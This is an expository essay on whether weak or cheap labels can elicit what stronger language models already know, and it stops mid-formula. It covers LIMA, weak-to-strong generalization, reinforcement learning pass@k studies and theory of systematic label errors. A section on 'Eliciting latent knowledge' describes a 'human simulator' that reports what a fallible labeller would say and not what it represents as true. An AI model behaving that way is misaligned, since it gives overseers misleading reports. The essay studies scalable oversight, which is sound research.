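# Whether cheap, weak labels can bring out what a stronger AI model already knows

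## The argument from elicitation to cheap labels

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, they turn the result into something people can use, such as an assistant that follows instructions. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which continues the adjustment on a much smaller set of examples picked for the task. These examples often come with labels. A label is a judgement about the right output for one input, for example that a program is secure or that one summary is better than another.

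Post-training relies on people to specify the behaviour they want. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) says that good human supervision is difficult or impossible to get for models with superhuman capabilities. Supervision becomes difficult well before models reach that level. For example, a reviewer checking a long program for security flaws only has to find one to label it insecure, but to label it secure they have to rule out every flaw, including kinds that nobody has described yet.

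People are bad at finding security flaws in code unless they try hard. In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) ran an online code-review experiment with 150 participants, most of whom reported three or more years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, and adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites earlier work according to which manual review can be impractical because finding one vulnerability takes several reviewers. Some flaws still get past everyone for years. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known primarily for its security, which means that any reviewer who had passed that code in the meantime was wrong.

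Expert time is also expensive. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters advertise up to $120 an hour for software engineers who help train AI systems. At that rate, a label that takes an engineer eight hours costs up to $960. A junior programmer would charge less, and a small AI model would do the same labeling for almost nothing, but both would make more mistakes. Weak labels are training labels from a supervisor less capable than the model being trained, so they are sometimes wrong. If they were good enough for training, most of the labeling cost would disappear.

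### The four steps

The reason to think they might be good enough runs like this:

1. The strong model already represents the answer.
2. Post-training mostly selects among behaviours that the model acquired in pretraining.
3. Selecting a behaviour takes less information than teaching one.
4. So labels that are cheap and partly wrong can suffice.

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to use or report a capability or knowledge it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) base their hopes for weak supervision on this distinction. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some sense of whether that code does what the user asked, so "we simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows."

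Here, saying that a model "knows" an answer means only that something in its internal computation determines the right answer and that training could connect it to the output. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, describe a practical sign of such knowledge. They found that a model fine-tuned on a few dozen or a few hundred question-answer pairs often answered new, semantically unrelated questions with nontrivial accuracy. The fine-tuning pairs did not contain those answers, so pretraining must have supplied them.

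Step 2 is a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that post-training mainly selects format and style. Researchers dispute this hypothesis, partly because its central terms are vague. Critics have shown that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a good deal of post-training.

Step 3 has a cleaner rationale, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) states in terms of information. If a learner has *m* equally likely candidate rules for a task, one of them right, its uncertainty is log₂ *m* bits. A single example whose label fits only one of the rules removes all of that uncertainty. With eight rules it removes three bits, even though the label itself could take only two values. The paper illustrates this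 with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all acceptable replies. A model that can produce all three needs perhaps one example to settle which kind of reply the task calls for, while a model that cannot add needs many more.

That is the lucky case. A two-valued label carries at most one bit on average, so a learner should expect to need about three labels to identify one of eight rules, and about twenty to identify one of a million. Twenty labels is still very little data compared with what pretraining uses.

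Donoway and colleagues also define a way to measure how much a model takes from its labels. Let the model predict each label before training on it, and add up its losses, where a loss is the model's surprise at the label in bits. Then subtract the loss the finished model would incur on the same number of fresh examples. They call the difference excess description length:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − *n* · L_test(θ*)

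Here θᵢ₋₁ is the model's parameters before it trains on example *i*, which has input xᵢ and label yᵢ; ℓ is the loss on that example; *n* is the number of examples; and L_test(θ*) is the average loss of the finished model on new data. If the labels are random and independent of the inputs, the expected EDL is zero however long the training lasts, because such labels contain nothing that could help on a new example.

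Measurements on real models mostly agree with step 3. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same quantity, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, measures trained parameters instead of examples. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and a hundred parameters seem too few to hold a new skill of any size. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap.

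*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the computer program needed to make a given model perform well on a task. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. But for models that had only been pretrained, performance typically kept improving until the programs reached megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. So step 3 looks safe for a large part of a model's performance, but less so for the last part.

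None of this yet establishes step 4. In the learner with *m* rules, the surviving rule is the right one only because the label was right. One wrong label at the decisive moment would make the learner discard the right rule just as confidently. Because selection needs little information, we can infer that a small signal can move the model a long way, but not which way a faulty signal will move it.

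### Three claims about labels

"Cheap labels suffice" can mean at least three things, and people who find one of them convincing tend to help themselves to the others.

- Few labels suffice.
- Inaccurate labels suffice.
- Labels from a less capable supervisor suffice.

Step 3 supports the claim about few labels only if those labels are correct. The claim about inaccurate labels also depends on errors cancelling out. If the errors are random and there are enough labels, the right rule will still match more of the labels than any rival rule. A developer therefore can't simply combine the savings from using fewer labels with the savings from using less accurate ones. Ten thousand labels may be enough even if three thousand are wrong at random, but ten labels with three wrong give a developer little to go on. Mallen and Belrose treat elicitation as a budgeting problem, in which spending more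 on the quality of labels leaves less money for buying more of them.

The claim about less capable supervisors is the one that matters for models that outperform their overseers. It is also the hardest to defend, because these supervisors make systematic errors. Suppose a developer has labels for 1,000 programs, 800 of the labels are correct, and the model could adopt either of two rules. Rule A tracks whether a program is secure, and Rule B tracks whether it looks secure to a junior reviewer. The rules classify 200 of the programs differently.

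If the 200 errors are random flips, rule A matches 800 labels and rule B matches about 680, so training favours rule A. If the junior reviewer writes the labels, the 200 errors fall exactly on the 200 programs where the two rules disagree. Rule A still matches 800 labels, but rule B matches all 1,000, so training favours rule B even though the labels are 80% accurate in both cases.

An error is independent if nobody could predict it from the input, and systematic if it follows a pattern in the input that a capable model can learn. Burns and colleagues say that their weak supervisors' errors depend on the example and are much harder to deal with than uniform label noise. Evidence that a model performs well despite randomly flipped labels is therefore only weak evidence that it would overcome a weaker supervisor's systematic errors.

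A less capable supervisor can also give accurate labels if it sticks to easy cases. Our junior reviewer might label only short, simple programs and get nearly all of them right. The developer would then have to hope for what researchers call easy-to-hard generalization, in which the model carries the behaviour over to long programs. The model would have few label errors to copy, but no labels would cover the hard cases.

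### Measuring how far a student passes its supervisor

To test the claim about less capable supervisors, Burns and colleagues replace the human with a small model. They fine-tune the small model on ground-truth labels, which are known to be correct, and have it label a new set of examples. They then fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those weak labels. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels and call its performance the strong ceiling. If the student outperforms the small model that labelled its data, they call this weak-to-strong generalization.

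Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Say the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student gained 10 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

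A student can achieve a respectable PGR while copying many of its supervisor's mistakes. In the example, the supervisor gets 40 of every 100 questions wrong. If each question has two possible answers and the student keeps all 60 of the supervisor's correct ones, it has corrected 10 mistakes and repeated the other 30. Researchers also can't compute the PGR for a task whose answers nobody can check, because both the scores and the ceiling depend on ground truth. They have to measure it on tasks with known answers and argue that the result carries over.

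### Two models that training may not tell apart

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, distinguishes two ways a student that represents the right answers could respond to questions. A direct translator reports what it represents as true. A human simulator predicts what the human labeller would say, so it would repeat those 30 mistakes.

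For example, a labeller might mark programs as secure or insecure. The first program sends passwords over the network in plain text. The labeller spots this, and the direct translator and the human simulator both answer "insecure". The second program has two modules that are harmless separately but together let an attacker in. The labeller reads each module, finds nothing wrong and writes "secure". If both models represent the flaw, the direct translator answers "insecure" and the human simulator answers "secure".

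The two are indistinguishable on programs of the first kind, so a training set made up only of such programs gives no reason to prefer either. Once the training set includes the second program and the labeller's verdict on it, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the labeller's mistake. The two differ as rule A and rule B did, except that rule B is now a model of a person. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training models under several grades of oversight, still uses these terms and begins from the same contrast.

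The same two possibilities exist when the supervisor is a small model. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, and one that reported everything it represents would have a PGR of about 1. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's plain-language summary of the study, says the critical question is whether the student will follow the supervisor's underlying intent on problems where the labels are incomplete or flawed.

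### Which evidence bears on which step

Step 1 is hard to test on its own because, as Donoway and colleagues note, a model with a latent capability can behave exactly like a model without it. A high strong ceiling is some evidence that the model already had the answer, though training on correct labels may also have taught it something. Researchers can also build a model so that they know in advance what it represents, then test whether they can elicit it.

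Researchers can test step 2 by comparing models before and after post-training, and step 3 by counting the examples, parameters or bits that an improvement requires. Training with random rewards also bears on step 2, because a model that improves under a signal unrelated to the right answers cannot have learned those answers from the signal. Such a result is also a reason for caution about step 4, since some of the gain seen after training on weak labels might have occurred without them. When a model trains successfully on labels it generated itself, this suggests that steps 1 and 2 hold for that task, and that an outside supervisor may have had less to add than expected.

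Step 4 draws on the widest range of work. Theoretical work can identify the patterns of error under which training still favors the right rule. Budget studies compare many cheap labels with a few good ones. Weak-to-strong experiments test the step most directly. In those by Burns and colleagues, students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, by margins that varied widely between tasks. Experiments that change the pattern of errors while holding label accuracy fixed can separate the claim about inaccurate labels from the claim about less capable supervisors. The severest test uses models deliberately built to misreport what they know. Step 1 holds by construction in these models, so missing knowledge cannot explain a failure.

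## Studies of whether post-training teaches or selects

The idea that post-training selects rather than teaches comes from studies that produced a usable assistant by changing a pretrained model very little. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* and gave it its usual wording. They reasoned that if a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune it.

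### A thousand examples, or three

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 prompts with responses. Of these, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the remaining 50 from an existing collection. They varied the prompts as much as they could but gave all the responses the style of a helpful assistant.

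Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same pretrained model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

In follow-up experiments more relevant to weak labels, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. Using up to sixteen times as many examples of the same kind didn't improve the score, but removing the quality and style filters lowered it by half a point. So LIMA supports the claim that a few labels are enough, but if anything it counts against the claim that sloppy labels are. The filters removed answers with few votes as well as answers of the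 wrong length or in the first person, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to errors in the answers.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a prompt instead of post-training. They gave a base model, which has only been through pretraining, a general instruction and three example answers, about 670 words in all, followed by the user's question. OpenAI models graded the replies from 1 to 5. The base Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. The prompt also scored higher than post-training for the larger Llama-2-70b (4.74 to 4.67), but lower for the weaker Llama-2-7b (4.33 to 4.47).

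They also looked at what post-training changes, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They let the chat version of Llama-2-7b write an answer. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Many of the remaining tokens concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". The two models mostly agreed on the words that carried the facts.

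This count slightly overstates how closely the base model matches the chat model, because at every position the base model continues text that the chat model has begun. It also gives every token the same weight. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a chat model adds up a bakery bill of $204, $160 and $330 and correctly writes $694. The base model would have written 8 as the first digit of the total. The two models agree on dozens of other tokens, but this one determines whether the answer is right. Lin and colleagues themselves say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

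### What keeps improving after the style is right

If graders reward a pleasant style, a study that relies on graders will find that style is most of what post-training adds. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, therefore used standardized tests. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy followed a power law:

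P ∝ D^(1/*b*)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted for each model and task. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so accuracy does not level off within the range tested.

They also compared two versions of Llama-3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and one on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the second 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's responses in 84.4% of cases. GPT-4o's preferences did agree with accuracy on the multi-step questions. Using its mathematics preferences as training labels, however, would have steered a model towards the responses of the version that solved fewer problems.

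The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Improvements in formatting had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that post-training is mainly about format. It is less clear whether the model was learning to reason or, as Raghavendra and colleagues allow, learning to apply reasoning it already had.

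Their other experiment used facts the model could not have learned in pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One was directly about the event, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They then introduced the events to the base model and to a copy already trained in multi-step reasoning on older material.

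Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on the two-step questions from 12% to 37%, and the copy's from 27% to 55%. So post-training can add facts, and the two models gained about equally. Putting the event in the prompt instead raised the base model to 34% and the copy to 71%, which suggests that the reasoning training mainly helped the model use a fact in front of it. Because the hypothesis is worded "almost entirely", a few new facts are only weak evidence against it. The difference between teaching and selecting still matters for weak labels, because a model that learns a fact from its labels has no knowledge of its own to correct them.

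Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers through many layers of computation, and a final output layer converts that list into a score for each possible next token. They define superficial knowledge as whatever the output layer can pick up while all the earlier layers stay as pretraining left them. To extract it, they trained the base model's output layer to match the chat model's predictions. On tests of toxic and harmful replies, this closed the whole gap between the base model and the chat model. On GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, it did not:

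| Llama-2 model and test | Base model | Output layer retrained | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B, GSM8K | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The missing points show that the chat models differ from the base models in more than word choice, but not that they know more, because the output layer may be a poor place to access what the base models know. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning changes the last layers most. Yet when they restricted training to the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems, against 28% for a standard method that spreads changes over all layers. Training only the top fifth or only the bottom fifth of the layers made performance worse.

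### The hypothesis as a claim about program length

Part of this disagreement comes from the vague terms of the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to settle it with a five-part definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. A task T consists of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a scoring function S. For school mathematics, S gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other.
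2. A program P earns the average score of its answers: score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))], where x is a randomly drawn input.
3. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ: C(T_δ) = min {len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ}.
4. The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the same minimum for programs that may also use a model with parameters θ, at no cost in length.
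5. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference between the two: I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch is presumably very long, because it has to handle English, plan a solution and calculate. A program that can call a language model might need little more than a good prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore restate the hypothesis to say that many tasks of practical interest are complex on their own, but a short program can perform them well once it has access to a pretrained model.

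No procedure can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built programs and measured their lengths, which gives an upper bound on the shortest length. Some of the programs contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. Others contain a small set of extra parameters to attach to the model, or just a compressed prompt. These three types correspond to the older arguments that a few examples, a few parameters or a prompt are enough, and the researchers can now compare them in bits. Each program's length includes its own code and data but not standard software libraries.

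Without adaptation, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A similarly short program raised Olmo3-7B's score for translation from English to French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a scale that measures overlap with a human translation. Further gains took much longer programs. Raising Olmo3-32B from 72.2% to 78.4% on GSM8K took a program roughly 275 times as long, and the smaller SmolLM3 kept improving until its program reached about 6 gigabytes.

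The paper also uses its new definition to answer the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to predict that performance saturates after a few examples, and showed that it doesn't. Under the new definition the hypothesis makes no such prediction, because the definition includes a performance target, δ. Reaching 72% may take very little information while going from 72% to 80% takes a great deal, so steady improvement with more data is compatible with a short program that already does well. Chen and colleagues limit superficial knowledge to what retraining a model's output layer can reach. The paper finds no reason for this limit, and shows that retraining Olmo3-7B's output layer produces a long program with poor accuracy.

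The reply works, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues choose not to define how short a program must be or how high its performance must be, and they study the whole curve instead. Finding a short program also proves that the task is easy given the model, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the task is hard, because the shortest program found is only an upper bound.

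Their results also leave open the possibility that post-training teaches the model something. No program they tried got the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4% accuracy on GSM8K, while the best accuracy after post-training was 82.8%. However, SmolLM3's developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training data, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

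In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several attempts at a problem without being shown a solution, and a program checks each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. Reinforcement learning has led Go programs to strategies that no human showed them, and many researchers expected it to lead language models to new ways of reasoning.

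Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the base model could already solve the same problems if it had more attempts. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they draw *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the *c* correct ones:

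pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the probability that all *k* chosen attempts are wrong. If a model gets 5 of 100 attempts at a problem right, its pass@1 is 5%, its pass@10 is about 42%, and its pass@100 is 100%. Average accuracy alone would make the model seem almost unable to solve the problem, even though it sometimes does.

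With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better throughout. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, coding and problems with images. In one of the team's own runs, 450 steps of training raised the share of new mathematics problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model 19, all of which the base model could also solve. On a block of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the model it started from had missed.

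A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem may guess the right answer, including on AIME, where answers are whole numbers below 1,000. So Yue and colleagues checked the successful attempts on the hardest problems by hand. The base model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 hard GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems.

Their standard may have been too lenient. In one of the two AIME solutions they print as correct, the base model uses the right formula but makes two addition errors of 100, getting 1,924 instead of 2,024 for one sum and 805 instead of 905 for another. The errors cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73. This is less of a concern for the coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

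These results support step 2 of the argument for weak labels, because training mostly made the model do more often what it could already do. They give less support to step 1, because the checking program picked out the correct attempts. A model that reaches the right answer once in 256 attempts can produce it but may not represent it as right, and the other 255 attempts give some reason to doubt that it does.

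Yue and colleagues found that one kind of post-training, distillation, widened the range of problems a model could solve. In distillation, a model trains on long solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. A weak supervisor can't help in this way, since by assumption it has no better solutions to show.

A later paper, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), reports that the pattern depends on the task and the size of the model. On AIME, the pass@k curves of a trained 7-billion-parameter model and its base model cross, as Yue and colleagues would predict. At 32 billion parameters, the trained model stays ahead throughout. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings, which affects the evidence on both sides.

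Longer training may also matter, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether scaling it up would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) continued a run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off. Accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper considers this a modest but real gain in reasoning, smaller than the gain from better formatting.

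However, the paper also examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right after reinforcement learning but had got wrong before it, when always choosing the most likely next token. With random sampling, the base model solved them in 23.5% of single attempts and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. A higher score therefore does not by itself show a new ability, even if it reflects better reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, which usually means ordering problems by difficulty, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

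Whether post-training teaches or selects is still disputed. The case for selection is good for short runs on small models, but it would be rash to extend it to much longer training on larger ones.

### What a short program leaves open

Even if post-training always selects rather than teaches, and half a kilobyte is enough to bring out most of what a model can do, a developer still has to find the right half kilobyte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, and they found their programs using training data and a score based on correct answers. The short length of these programs therefore doesn't show that a developer could find them using labels that are often wrong.

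Suppose the scoring function S in their definition instead gave a point for matching what a junior code reviewer would write. A pretrained model may make this task just as easy as the original, since it has read a great deal of what people write about code. Both tasks would then have short programs, so program length gives no reason to expect training to find the program for the original task rather than the one that matches the reviewer. Which one it finds depends on the labels, and the reviewer's labels favour the second, as they favoured rule B.

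Wrong labels would do little harm in some cases. According to earlier research cited by Lin and colleagues, the examples in a prompt matter mainly for their style and format rather than their truth. If a model gives its own best answer once it sees that the task calls for one word, "secure" or "insecure", the examples only have to show that format, and a wrong example shows it as well as a correct one. Such labels are harmless because they carry no information about which programs are secure. But once the model could plausibly report either its own view or the reviewer's, the labels have to carry that information.

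The reinforcement learning studies did not test weak labels, because their rewards came from programs that compared answers with known solutions or ran the code. With those rewards, one good attempt in 256 is enough to steer the model towards better ones. If a junior reviewer assigns the rewards instead, training will also favour any insecure program that the reviewer mistakes for a secure one.

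## Theory of when wrong labels still select the right answer

In a 2024 blog post, researchers at EleutherAI, a group that studies open AI models, describe weak-to-strong generalization in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is how plausible it considers each hypothesis before seeing any data, and then shifts towards the hypotheses that fit the data better. Weak labels fit copying the supervisor better than they fit the truth, just as the junior reviewer's labels fit rule B better. But a pretrained student may start with a higher prior on the truth, and if that prior is strong enough, the student will answer correctly anyway.

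Burns and colleagues explained their results by salience. In their account, pretraining makes some tasks easy for the student to pick up, while the supervisor's imperfect heuristics may be harder to learn. An advantage of the Bayesian version is that we can put numbers into it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a student has two candidate behaviours for answering yes-or-no questions. One always gives the true answer, and the other gives the wrong answer on 10% of questions. The student assumes that each label matches whichever behaviour is right 70% of the time.

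Labels on the other 90% of questions make no difference, because both behaviours fit them equally well. On a disputed question, a label multiplies the odds of the behaviour it matches by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds lets us add the evidence from each label instead of multiplying, in units called nats. Each label on a disputed question adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 nats for the behaviour it matches, and odds of 1,000 to 1 amount to 6.9 nats.

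**Case A: independent errors.** The labels are true 70% of the time and the errors fall at random. The student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the truth. On disputed questions, 70% of labels favour the truth and 30% favour the rival, so the truth gains on average

0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.034 nats per label.

About 204 labels bring the odds to even, and any further labels favour the truth.

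**Case B: systematic errors.** The labels always match the rival, which makes them 90% accurate. This time the student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth. Every disputed label counts against the truth, which loses on average

0.1 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.085 nats per label.

About 82 labels erase the lead. After 1,000 labels, the odds against the truth are more than 10³³ to 1.

So the more accurate labels do worse, and adding more of them makes the result worse still. What matters is their accuracy on the disputed questions, which is 70% in case A and zero in case B. If *d* is the share of questions in dispute, *a* is the accuracy of the labels on those questions and *q* is the reliability that the student assumes, then after *n* labels the expected log-odds of the truth are

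log-odds(*n*) = log-odds(0) + *n* · *d* · (2*a* − 1) · ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

With enough labels, the student will favour the truth if *a* is above one half and reject it if *a* is below. The prior affects only how many labels this takes, and its effect is small because it enters as a logarithm. In case B, a student that started at a million to one in favour of the truth would stop favouring it after about 163 labels instead of 82.

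Real fine-tuning differs from this in ways that can help the student. The training set is finite and may run out before the labels overwhelm the prior. Developers can also use early stopping, ending training before the student fits the labels as closely as it could. Burns and colleagues found that on some tasks the student's true accuracy rose and then fell during training. EleutherAI describes this as overfitting to the supervisor rather than to individual examples. The student learns patterns in the supervisor's errors that recur on new questions, so testing it against fresh weak labels would not reveal the problem.

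Gradient descent also adjusts parameters step by step rather than comparing two finished behaviours, and it can end up with a mixture of both. Nobody knows how to write down a language model's prior, and a developer can't rely on the prior alone. EleutherAI considers a process in which a student labels its own training data, a fresh copy is trained on those labels, and the cycle repeats many times. The student might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function has nothing to do with the task.

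### Students that cannot copy the mistakes

Formal results replace the prior with something easier to use in a proof, such as a limit on the functions that the student can learn. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, take this approach for tasks where the answer is a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. Their student keeps its pretrained representation of the input fixed and learns only a final function on top of it. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and they call the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the weak labels the *misfit*. They prove that

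error of student ≤ error of supervisor − misfit.

If the supervisor's error is 0.5 and the misfit is 0.2, the student's error is at most 0.3. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The set of functions that the student can learn is convex, so it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds if the student trains only a linear final layer.
- The set contains the true function.
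- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Call the true function *f*, the supervisor's function *w* and the trained student *s*. Expanding the square gives

E(*w* − *f*)² = E(*s* − *f*)² + E(*s* − *w*)² + 2E[(*f* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)].

If the last term were negative, moving *s* slightly towards *f* would bring it closer to *w*. Convexity guarantees that the student could have made that move, but *s* was already as close to *w* as possible. So the last term is at least zero, and dropping it gives the theorem.

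The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor's errors, so they can be systematic. However, a student that can represent the supervisor's function exactly will learn it, in which case the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. For the theorem to guarantee a gain, the student must be able to represent the truth but not the supervisor's mistakes. That is plausible for a linear layer on a fixed representation, but much less so for a large model whose parameters are all trainable.

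A developer who sees a student disagree with its labels needs some other reason to think the student is right. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one, the amount of disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the data for learning representations from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, which left the larger network with the worse representation.

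A second theorem allows for a finite training set and a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms. To test the result, Charikar and colleagues trained a pretrained chemistry model separately on labels from each of eight smaller models that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. They subtracted each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and picked the student with the smallest difference. This student was the best of the eight, but its true error was 1.07 and the difference was 0.90, so the extra terms were not negligible. The method also requires the supervisor's true error, which a developer can't measure without some correct labels.

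*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of *k* strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as *k* grows.

### Mistakes with correct neighbours

A student could also be unable to copy mistakes because it treats similar inputs alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) builds its theory on this idea. It treats the supervisor's mistakes as fixed rather than as random noise, since a weaker model that labels the same input twice will make the same mistake twice. Whether the student copies a wrong label then depends on how similar inputs are labeled.

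Their main example is a crude rule for classifying film reviews. The rule labels a review "positive" if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", and "negative" if it uses "horrible" more often. Reviews that use the two words equally often, or use neither, get no label. The rule wrongly labels a review positive if it calls a film "an incredible waste of time". But a paraphrase might call the film "a horrible waste of time", which the rule would label correctly. A student model that gives both versions the same answer has to contradict one of the labels. If mislabelled reviews have enough correctly labelled neighbours like this paraphrase, the student can fit the labels best by giving the right answer for both.

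Lang and colleagues measure this with a number *c*, which they call expansion. Take any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs from those that the student could produce by answering correctly. The share of wrongly labelled inputs that have a neighbour in this set must be more than *c* times the set's share of the correctly labelled inputs. For inputs that belong to the same true class, they prove that

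true error ≤ weak error + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2α*r* / (1 − 2α).

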